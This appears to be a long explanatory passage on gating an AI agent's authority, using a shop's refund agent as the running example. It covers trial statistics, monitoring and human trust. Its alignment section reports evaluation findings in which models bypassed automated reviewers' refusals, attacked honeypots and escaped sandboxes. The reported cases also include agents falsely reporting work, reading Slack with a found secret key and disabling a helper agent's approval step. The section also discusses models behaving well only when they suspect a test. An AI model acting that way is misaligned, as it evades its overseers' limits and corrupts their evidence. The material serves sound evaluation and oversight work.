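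The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Alenezi calls *pⁿ* an upper bound because real errors are often correlated and can cascade. But when errors cluster in the same tasks, *pⁿ* underestimates the success rate. Suppose the shop's agent fails every step on 5% of complaints, perhaps because they are in a language it can't read, and makes no mistakes on the others. Its success rate per step is still 95%, but it completes 95% of complaints rather than the 36% given by *pⁿ*.

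Kelly and colleagues found the same effect. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would have about a 70% chance of answering a given question correctly on all 16 tries. The measured figure was 92.4%, because it mostly failed the same few questions repeatedly.

With a cascading error, such as opening the wrong customer's order at the start, every later step may look correct to the agent, so it is less likely to notice the mistake. Measuring success on separate steps would therefore overestimate how often the agent recovers. The shop can avoid guessing how errors interact by testing refunds from the first message to the final payment.

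### How many clean trials a gate needs

Suppose the agent handles a run of refunds without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* clean refunds in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, as long as the refunds are independent. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with that record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for *f*. The answer is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

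*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing every trial without a failure. The agent's true failure rate may be far below the bound, since even a perfect agent would get the same bound from the same number of trials.

The table applies this to a shop that handles 20 small claims a day.

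| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance that an agent failing 2% of the time passes | Time at 20 claims a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% | 2.5 days |
| 149 | 2.0% | 5% | 7.5 days |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 15 days |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically zero | 150 days |

Fifty actions without an error, the window AWS uses in its design, are weak evidence because an agent that gets one refund in 50 wrong on average would meet that standard more than a third of the time. A perfect benchmark score also leaves uncertainty. Most models tested by Kelly and colleagues got at least one of 16 tries right in all 136 groups of questions, but the margin of error on that 100% extends down to 97.3%.

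Demanding a perfect record also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in a thousand refunds has about a 26% chance of making a mistake in 299. The shop could instead allow at most one mistake in 473 refunds. Passing that test still shows, at the same 95% level, that the failure rate is below 1%, and the good agent's chance of passing rises from 74% to 92%. The shop has to choose this rule before the trial starts, or it will be tempted to forgive the first mistake after seeing it.

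The acceptable failure rate depends on the size of the refund. If the agent wrongly pays 1% of $20 claims, the shop loses an average of 20 cents per claim. To keep the same average loss on $500 claims, the agent could wrongly pay no more than 0.04% of them. It would take about 7,500 trials without an error to show that the agent meets this limit, and a shop with two such claims a day would need more than ten years to collect them.

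High-stakes work therefore needs the most evidence, and that evidence often takes the longest to collect. Driverless-car companies face the same problem because fatal crashes are rare per mile. The shop can't wait ten years, so it has to rely partly on other protections, such as payment limits, human approval and tests with many more difficult claims than it normally receives.

### What breaks the calculation

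These numbers are easy to misuse, because an owner whose agent fails its first trial of 50 refunds may run another. An agent that fails on 2% of refunds has a 36% chance of passing one such trial, but a 74% chance of passing at least one of three. The problem is worse if the owner promotes the agent as soon as its last 50 refunds are clean. On average, the agent with the 2% failure rate will reach that point after only 87 refunds. Even an agent that fails on 5% of refunds will reach it after an average of about 240, or 12 days at the shop's usual rate.

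The simplest remedy is to fix the length of the trial in advance and count every failure, including those from earlier attempts with the same agent. An owner who wants to check the results as they come in can use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checking. The owner chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 0.5%, and an unacceptable one, say 2%, and starts a score at 1. A clean refund is slightly more likely at the acceptable rate, so it multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. A failure is four times as likely at the unacceptable rate, so it divides the score by four.

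The shop promotes the agent if the score reaches 20 and ends the trial if it falls to 1/20. An agent that fails 2% of the time has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the owner checks the score. An agent with a perfect record reaches 20 after 198 refunds, and each failure means it needs about 91 more successful refunds.

Similar test cases make the sample look larger than it is. If the shop writes 30 complaints and rewords each one ten times, it doesn't have 300 independent trials. An agent that misunderstands the returns policy may get all ten versions of a complaint wrong, and one that happens to know the answer may get all ten right.

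Repeated runs of the same task have this problem too. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.69 between an agent's results on repeated attempts at the same problem, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical results. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, five attempts at each of 60 complaints, or 300 runs, provide about as much evidence as 88 independent trials. If all 300 were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 3.4% instead of 1%. The correlation for refunds may be quite different, so the shop would have to measure it.

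The remedy is to count distinct complaints rather than runs. Many tasks in *Argo-Bench* (2026) are variants of the same scenario, so its margins of error come from resampling the 146 scenarios, keeping each one's variants together. The shop can do the same and draw its complaints from different customers, products and times of year. Repeated runs still help measure consistency, but they can't replace new complaints.

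The calculation also applies only to the kind of work that was in the trial. Suppose the agent makes 299 correct refund proposals, but only six are for more than $150. The upper bound on its failure rate is 1% for that mix of claims, but 39% for claims over $150 alone. The shop would have almost no direct evidence about how reliably the agent handles these larger claims if the next stage let it pay them by itself.

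To fix this, the shop should keep the agent at the fourth stage until it has made enough proposals above $150. The shop should score each proposal as the agent wrote it, before the clerk's edits, and restart the count if the model, tools or returns policy changes. Tests with reworded complaints and faulty tools can show how much the agent depends on familiar conditions. The shop can't learn from any of this how fraudsters will respond to a higher limit, so it should treat the first weeks at each new limit as another trial.

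A low overall failure rate can also hide poor service to one group of customers. Suppose 5% of customers write in Spanish, and the agent gets 10% of their claims wrong but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall failure rate is about 1%, and half of the failures affect Spanish speakers. The shop needs separate results for each important group, with enough trials in each. At one Spanish claim a day, collecting 299 would take ten months. In the meantime, the shop should add old Spanish complaints to its offline tests or leave Spanish claims to clerks.

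Errors also differ in cost. Ten mistaken $5 payments in a thousand refunds cost the shop $50. If one of the ten is instead a $500 payment to a fraudster, the cost rises to $545, but the failure rate is still 1%. The shop should set a separate limit for each level of severity, for example allowing a few small errors in the amount but no payments to the wrong person. It also needs to check how well its auditors find mistakes. If they catch only 80% of errors and find none in 299 refunds, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.25%, not 1%.

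An agent may get few chances to make the worst mistakes in ordinary trials. If one claim in 500 is a serious attempt at fraud, a run of 299 claims has a 55% chance of including none. In that case, the shop would learn nothing from a clean record about how the agent handles fraud. It can learn more by writing 299 different fraudulent claims and testing the agent on those.

If the agent rejects every invented fraudulent claim, the upper bound on its failure rate against such fraud is 1%. Only one in 500 claims is a serious fraud, so the agent would wrongly pay a serious fraudster at most once in 50,000 claims. The shop could never have shown this by waiting for live cases. The result assumes that the invented frauds are as varied and convincing as real ones, and that fraud stays as rare as it was. Both assumptions become less safe as the refund limit rises.

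## Alignment: measuring whether an agent keeps to its limits

An agent can settle every claim correctly and still do things the shop never allowed. It might open a neighbor's order to check an address, or use a manager's password that someone left in a customer note. To catch either, the shop has to compare each step the agent took with the agent's permissions.

### What to count

A condition at a gate should be specific enough to check, such as "the agent tried to get around fewer than one refusal in a hundred" rather than "the agent must be aligned". Checking it requires a count of violations and a count of the occasions when the agent could have committed one, such as the times the payment service refused one of its requests.

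OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several counts of this kind. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. This one compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions in simulated office work | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask the user | 7.4% | 4.3% |
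| Destructive actions in simulated office work | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Retrying or bypassing a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Attacking a honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |

The office tasks measure whether an agent stays within its authorized scope. They use imitation email, messaging and sales programs, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Each task can be completed safely. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so Astra's 6.8% is not an estimate of how often it would make an unauthorized purchase in ordinary jobs.

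Written rules helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than Astra. They cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths and its destructive actions to zero. Astra's rate of data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the rules and 4.5% with them. These rates depend on both the model and its instructions, so an organization that writes its own instructions has to measure its own agent rather than rely on the developer's figure.

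The refusal test begins just after a second model, the reviewer, has blocked a command it judged unsafe. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the job. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying much the same command. In 0.3% of runs it went further and exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup. The failure rate rose to 7.3% when OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test later in September, so a small difference between two models on such a test may mean little.

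The shop should count two kinds of failure separately, because an agent that resubmits a refused $60 refund is a nuisance, while one that splits the $60 into three $20 refunds on different orders has found a way around the limit.

These tests used warnings, a weaker kind of barrier. The agent met something like an access-denied error and failed if it looked for another route to the same result. Most of the situations were low-stakes. Astra never tried to get past the reviewer's explicit refusal, but it worked around nearly one warning in five. The shop can't assume that an agent that accepts explicit refusals will also heed warnings.

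A false report is an agent's claim to have done something it did not do. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they encourage dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. When its search tool was unavailable, it was ten times as likely as Astra to leave that out of its answer. The shop can catch many false reports by comparing the agent's messages with other records. For example, the agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the payment service shows no payment. The shop should tolerate very few false reports, because they cast doubt on every other measurement that relies on the agent's own account.

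### Honeypot tests

Some limits are so obvious that nobody writes them down. A honeypot test gives the agent a chance to take a forbidden shortcut and records whether it does.

OpenAI built its honeypot after an incident in which agents working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. In each exercise, the agent must attack a designated target and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. For the honeypot, OpenAI took the hardest exercises and put a second copy of the flag in a nearby service outside the task. Reaching that copy took effort, so an agent could hardly do it by accident.

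OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The system card gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as 55.4%, and as 59.6% in the updated version of the test. In that version, GPT-5.6 Sol got the flag from the honeypot in 53.0% of cases and solved the assigned problem in 0.3%. Astra left the honeypot alone even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases.

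OpenAI measured these rates on selected tasks that were close to impossible, with the models at maximum reasoning effort and without the safeguards against hacking that customers' versions have. GPT-5.6 Sol's 56% is therefore weak evidence of how often it would break into something during an ordinary job. Astra's zero is also limited evidence, because the test covers only two planted services. OpenAI did not train Astra on honeypots like these, but it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks, so it treats the result as some evidence that this training carried over to a new situation.

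Anthropic ran related controlled tests on its own models and found Claude Mythos 5.2 less inclined to break out of a sandbox (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, and Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The 39% and OpenAI's 56% do not show which company's model was worse, because the shortcuts, the tasks and the definition of a violation all differ.

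The refund agent's honeypot could be a note in an order record containing a manager's code that lifts the $20 limit. The shop would then give the agent a valid $45 claim from an angry customer. The agent should pass the claim to a clerk.

### Replaying real work with a new model

A honeypot shows what an agent does under temptation. It can't show how often the agent would misbehave in a normal week. OpenAI estimates that with deployment simulation, which replays past real work with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has these steps when the model uses tools:

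1. Sample past conversations. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent traffic, after removing identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. Replay them. The new model writes the next response, in a setup as close as possible to the real product.
3. Simulate the tools. When the new model calls a tool, another language model supplies a plausible result, so the new model can't damage a live system.
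4. Grade the responses. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. Then a grading model with fixed instructions counts each known kind, and the resulting rate is the forecast.
5. Check the forecast. After release, the same graders go through real traffic from the new model, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

The last step is unusual in safety testing because it can show that the tester was wrong. Williams and colleagues applied it to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

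OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000, which is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one.

The forecasts also predicted well whether a problem would grow or shrink. Where the real rate changed by at least half, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The comparison method, a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had failed on, was right in 7 of 13 (54%), about the same as chance. But all 13 cases concern disallowed content, because the difficult prompts cover nothing else. When Williams and colleagues included misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tools, the simulation's accuracy was 84%, which is the better guide for someone deploying an agent.

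The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, but it was no more accurate overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half. These cases matter most at a gate, but nobody can identify them until the real rates are known.

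The largest error was for a behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated setup and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real setup, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An owner can make the simulated setup more accurate more easily than they can predict what customers will ask next.

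OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A shop with far fewer messages to replay could miss behavior that is much more common than that. If it replayed a month's 600 complaints and found no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%, by the same calculation as for clean trials.

### Replaying an agent's work

Agent tasks are harder to replay than chatbot conversations because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Giving an untested model access to the live services would risk the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent.

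Williams and colleagues tried simulated tools on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from work by the company's employees. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs chose the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the tool simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

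They also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehavior were close to those in the real record. This is a good check on the simulator but weaker evidence about a new model, which may take a different path through the task and make tool calls that the old one never made.

OpenAI used the method on Astra before release. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitoring model graded each result from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or about one in 740. Neither received any at severity 4, which is for conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

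A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags are independent, the real reduction is probably between 30% and 70%, with a best estimate of 53%. However, the flags come from a monitoring model, which can make mistakes. Some problems also got worse. For example, Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials.

The individual cases are useful to anyone setting permissions. In one, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. Astra found a running service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, a user wanted a helper agent to monitor failing code checks every hour and fix them. Astra scheduled the helper, switched on every available action for it and turned off the approval step. Even if an owner had carefully widened Astra's authority in stages, Astra would have skipped those stages for the helper.

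OpenAI regards these results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, since customers give the agent different work. Outside testers can't easily supply the missing evidence about customer use. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 and estimated the real rates of misbehavior to within roughly a factor of three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents than for the rest. The public chats contained very little agent work.

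The shop has an advantage over an outside tester because it has its own records. When the model's developer releases an update, the shop can replay last month's complaints and compare the old and new versions' violations before any customer uses the new one.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found much more misconduct in Astra than OpenAI's honeypot did. OpenAI's system card includes the results. AISI gave Astra hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's maintainers. The exercises and the attacks were all simulated, with language models simulating the tools.

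When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. The clearer rule removed almost all of the misconduct, so the shop has good reason to write its limits down. It also has good reason to enforce them in software, because two cases remained.

Astra's reasoning in these runs often mentioned the scope of the exercise, and it frequently asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Counting requests for permission would have rated Astra well despite this, so it is better to measure how often an agent waits for the answer.

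The model's rates of 0%, 0.06% and 12% differ because the three tests gave it different opportunities to fail. OpenAI's honeypot had two forbidden services, and a model could fail only by attacking one of them. AISI's exercise had an imitation internet, with many more ways to go wrong and instructions that left the boundary unclear. The Codex tasks were ordinary office work, and most of them offered little reason to break a rule. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol also varied by test. Astra had no failures on the honeypot, which OpenAI modeled on a known incident, and about half Sol's failure rate on everyday coding.

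AISI also looked for sabotage of AI safety research and found none. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that bad data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

Apollo nonetheless declined to treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. It had only three days for testing, and Astra's reasoning contained a mention that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did.

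### When the agent suspects a test

Apollo's doubt applies to every result in this section. An agent that recognizes a test can behave well until it ends, and so pass any gate that depends on its behavior.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests. The share was higher in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two figures come from different tests, so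 they are not directly comparable.

Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves at a rate *m* when it doesn't. If it suspects a share *a* of the tests, the measured rate is (1 − *a*) × *m*. With *m* at 5% and *a* at 96%, the testers would measure 0.2%, or one violation in 500 tests. In live work, if it never suspected a test, the agent would commit a violation in one of every 20 opportunities.

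The same formula casts doubt on the sandbox result for Mythos 5.2, because the drop from 39% to 3.1% doesn't by itself show that the model improved. Suppose the model would still break out 39% of the time when it didn't suspect a test. If it suspected 96% of the tests and never broke out in those, the measured rate would be about 1.6%, which is lower than the 3.1% that Anthropic found. Nothing shows that this happened, since the 96% comes from a different test and a model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently.

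Suspecting that a test is fake can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's exercises, Astra's reasoning often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it had worked out that nobody could get hurt, the 12% figure overstates the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

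An agent that ignores its limits when it believes it is in a test could do real harm if that belief is wrong even once. Anthropic found four security incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

### Good behavior while the stakes are low

An agent may also behave well in work it knows is real, because it gains nothing by misbehaving yet. A dishonest cashier might not steal from the till for months if good conduct would earn them the keys to the safe. An agent with its own goal that required more authority would have the same reason to behave well through every early stage.

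More trials with small refunds help rule out ordinary mistakes, but not the possibility that the agent is honest only while the amounts are small. Suppose the shop owner thinks there is a one in ten chance that the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, and that otherwise it makes no mistakes. After 299 correct refunds, that chance falls to about one in 3,800, because an agent with that error rate would probably have made a mistake by then. Now suppose the owner instead thinks there is a one in ten chance that the agent is honest only with small amounts. After 299 honest refunds of $20, the chance is still one in ten. It would be the same after 30,000, because such an agent would produce the same record as an honest one.

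There are reasons to doubt that today's models behave well in tests while planning to misbehave later. A model would have to keep up the pretense in every run, and current models are inconsistent even on easy tasks. They also fail many tests that a careful schemer would pass. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked more than half of its honeypots, and Astra broke into imaginary projects while its reasoning questioned whether they were real. These failures look more like overeagerness. OpenAI attributes most of the misbehavior in its coding traffic to a mix of eagerness to finish and too generous a reading of what the user allowed.

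That argument gets weaker as models improve. A more capable agent would be more consistent, so the tests would catch fewer failures whether it was honest or just careful not to be caught. AISI also reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

The objection also applies to agents that are overeager but not scheming. An overeager agent may do no harm when handling $20 refunds because it never meets an obstacle in that job. If its limit is raised to $500 and it has to handle a dispute with a bank, it may start looking for credentials.

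### Three replies

One approach is to make tests so realistic that a model can't distinguish them from real work. Deployment simulation does this well for chat. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests.

It works less well for agents so far. In the Codex replay, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags. This is fair evidence that awareness doesn't explain Astra's better result, but it covers only awareness that appears in the written reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness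 into words.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In one set of hacking tests, AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. A model might detect any of these protections.

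Another approach is to look inside the model. A language model turns what it reads into long lists of numbers, and researchers can search these for a pattern that appears when the model seems to suspect a test. They can then suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, summarizes such an experiment. Suppressing the patterns made the model cooperate more with people who wanted to misuse it, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with the patterns suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without any suppression.

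So part of Mythos Preview's good behavior seemed to depend on suspecting a test, though most of its advantage over the older models did not. The experiment has limits, because researchers may have found only some of the patterns the model uses to recognize a test, and suppressing a pattern can affect the model in other ways. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, which the shop doesn't have, so the shop would have to rely on the developer's report.

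The remaining reply is to combine kinds of evidence that would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two tests misses one misaligned agent in five. If their misses are unrelated, only one such agent in 25 will get past both. If both miss the same agents, because those agents recognize tests, the second test adds nothing. An owner therefore learns less from ten more honeypots than from one honeypot, a replay of real work, a report from an outside tester and a search of the live logs. Anthropic ran such a log search to look for more incidents like its four. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out, and found no others as severe.

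The Institute for Security and Technology argues that pre-release evidence should no longer be the main basis for control. It would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorization. Live work removes most of the doubt about whether the agent is reacting to a test, but it doesn't solve the problem of low stakes.

The shop can partly close that gap by planting larger fake claims, written in the style of its own customers, among the real ones. For those claims, it would raise the agent's apparent limit to $500 and have the payment service report success without paying anyone. A few could include a tempting shortcut, such as the manager's code. Before trusting the results, the shop should check whether another model can pick out the planted claims, as OpenAI does with its simulated runs. If that model can, the agent may be able to as well, and the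 shop should keep the payment limit low until the fakes are harder to detect.

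## Trust: what approvals and interruptions measure

After a month of sensible proposals during the shop's test, the clerks may trust the agent enough to approve refunds at a glance. It would be a mistake for the owner to take the lack of complaints as a sign that the agent is ready for a higher limit, because the clerks' behavior can change while the agent stays the same.

### Trust and trustworthiness

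An agent is trustworthy if people have good reason to rely on it, which depends on its reliability and alignment. Trust is only their willingness to rely on it. The distinction comes from research on autopilots, factory controls and other automation, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. The two usually go together, but a busy clerk who distrusts the agent may still approve its proposals.

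Calibration, which earlier described an agent's confidence in itself, here means how well people's trust matches what a machine can do. People who trust a machine too much over-rely on it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to under-reliance, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit.

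Trust in a machine should also vary by function and change when its performance changes. If tests show that the agent reads images badly, the shop's clerks should rely on it less for photographs of damaged goods than for late parcels. They should be more careful for a while after a model update.

Programmers' trust in coding agents doesn't seem to depend very much on the task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers to rate how much autonomy they gave their agents in eleven activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. Much of the rest may come from individual developers giving agents more autonomy in some activities than in others, so the task may still matter. But two developers may give an agent very different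 amounts of autonomy for the same activity.

### What each measure can mean

Nobody can observe trust directly, so owners count what people do or ask them how they feel. In the table below, a turn is the work an agent does after a user's message.

| Measure | What it counts | A rise could mean | It could also mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of the agent's requests that people approve | Better requests | Less careful reading, or more trivial requests |
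| Automatic approval | Share of sessions in which the agent acts without asking | Confidence from experience | Impatience with prompts, or a new default setting |
| Interruptions | Share of turns in which a person stops the agent | More mistakes | Closer attention, or a user who already has what they need |
| Rejected proposals | Share of proposals that people turn down | Worse proposals | Stricter review, or a change of mind |
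| Interventions per task | Times a person steps in | An agent that needs more help | Harder tasks, or more attentive supervisors |
| Requests for clarification | How often the agent stops to ask | Better recognition of unclear instructions | Vaguer instructions, or needless questions |
| Survey answers | How much people say they trust or check the agent | Good experience | Familiarity, or answers that don't match behavior |

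In the earlier case of 1,000 proposed refunds, 50 are wrong. One clerk rejects exactly those 50, while another rejects 50 at random and catches only two or three of the wrong ones. Both clerks approve 95% of the proposals. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI output and under-reliance as rejecting correct output, and the second clerk does both. Nobody can tell the clerks apart by approval rate without also knowing which proposals were wrong. Research on trust has a similar weakness. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers often count how many times users follow an AI's predictions, and have to vary how trustworthy the AI is to learn whether that reliance was appropriate.

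Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high rate is not alarming in itself. If 1% of commands were unsafe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, and in its experiment most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

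Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently read some things more closely than others. A rejection may still be weak evidence about trust, since the user may only want to refine the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. For example, a clerk who rejects a $40 refund may think $25 is fairer, or that the customer is lying. The paper also recommends that these systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Approving a plan is also weaker supervision than it looks. Experienced developers often assume the agent will do what its plan describes, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

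The rate of automatic approval depends heavily on the product's settings. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. In August, Anthropic began making an automated reviewer, instead of permission prompts, the default on several plans. Any later rise in automatic approval may therefore reflect the new default rather than greater trust.

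Survey answers can be just as misleading. Among developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The sample came from social media and a paid survey site, so these percentages may not hold for all developers.

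People can also misjudge their own experience. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up when they had taken longer. The tools date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how fast today's agents are, but it is a good reason not to measure performance by satisfaction.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) brings together several of these measures, using two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code provided whole sessions, so the researchers could follow how users supervised the agent over time. Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build products on its models, provided 998,481 tool calls from a much wider range of agents. The researchers couldn't reliably link those calls into sessions, so they examined each one separately. For privacy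 reasons they also couldn't read the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step seldom needs to interrupt.

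The heaviest users may be unusual, though. The analysis, published on February 18, covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run.

Users can also interrupt more often per turn while supervising less per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt from a novice set off about five actions, and each prompt from an expert about 12. If turns grew that much as users gained experience, interrupting 5% of turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions, and interrupting 9% would mean 0.75. This is only a possibility, because the follow-up measured knowledge of the task rather than time with the tool, but the February figures don't rule it out.

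Many interruptions had little to do with distrust. In about 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help. Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it has some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

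Among Anthropic's own employees, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two changes together are better evidence than either alone. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also describes developers handing some reviewing and monitoring to other agents, so fewer human interventions do not necessarily mean less checking.

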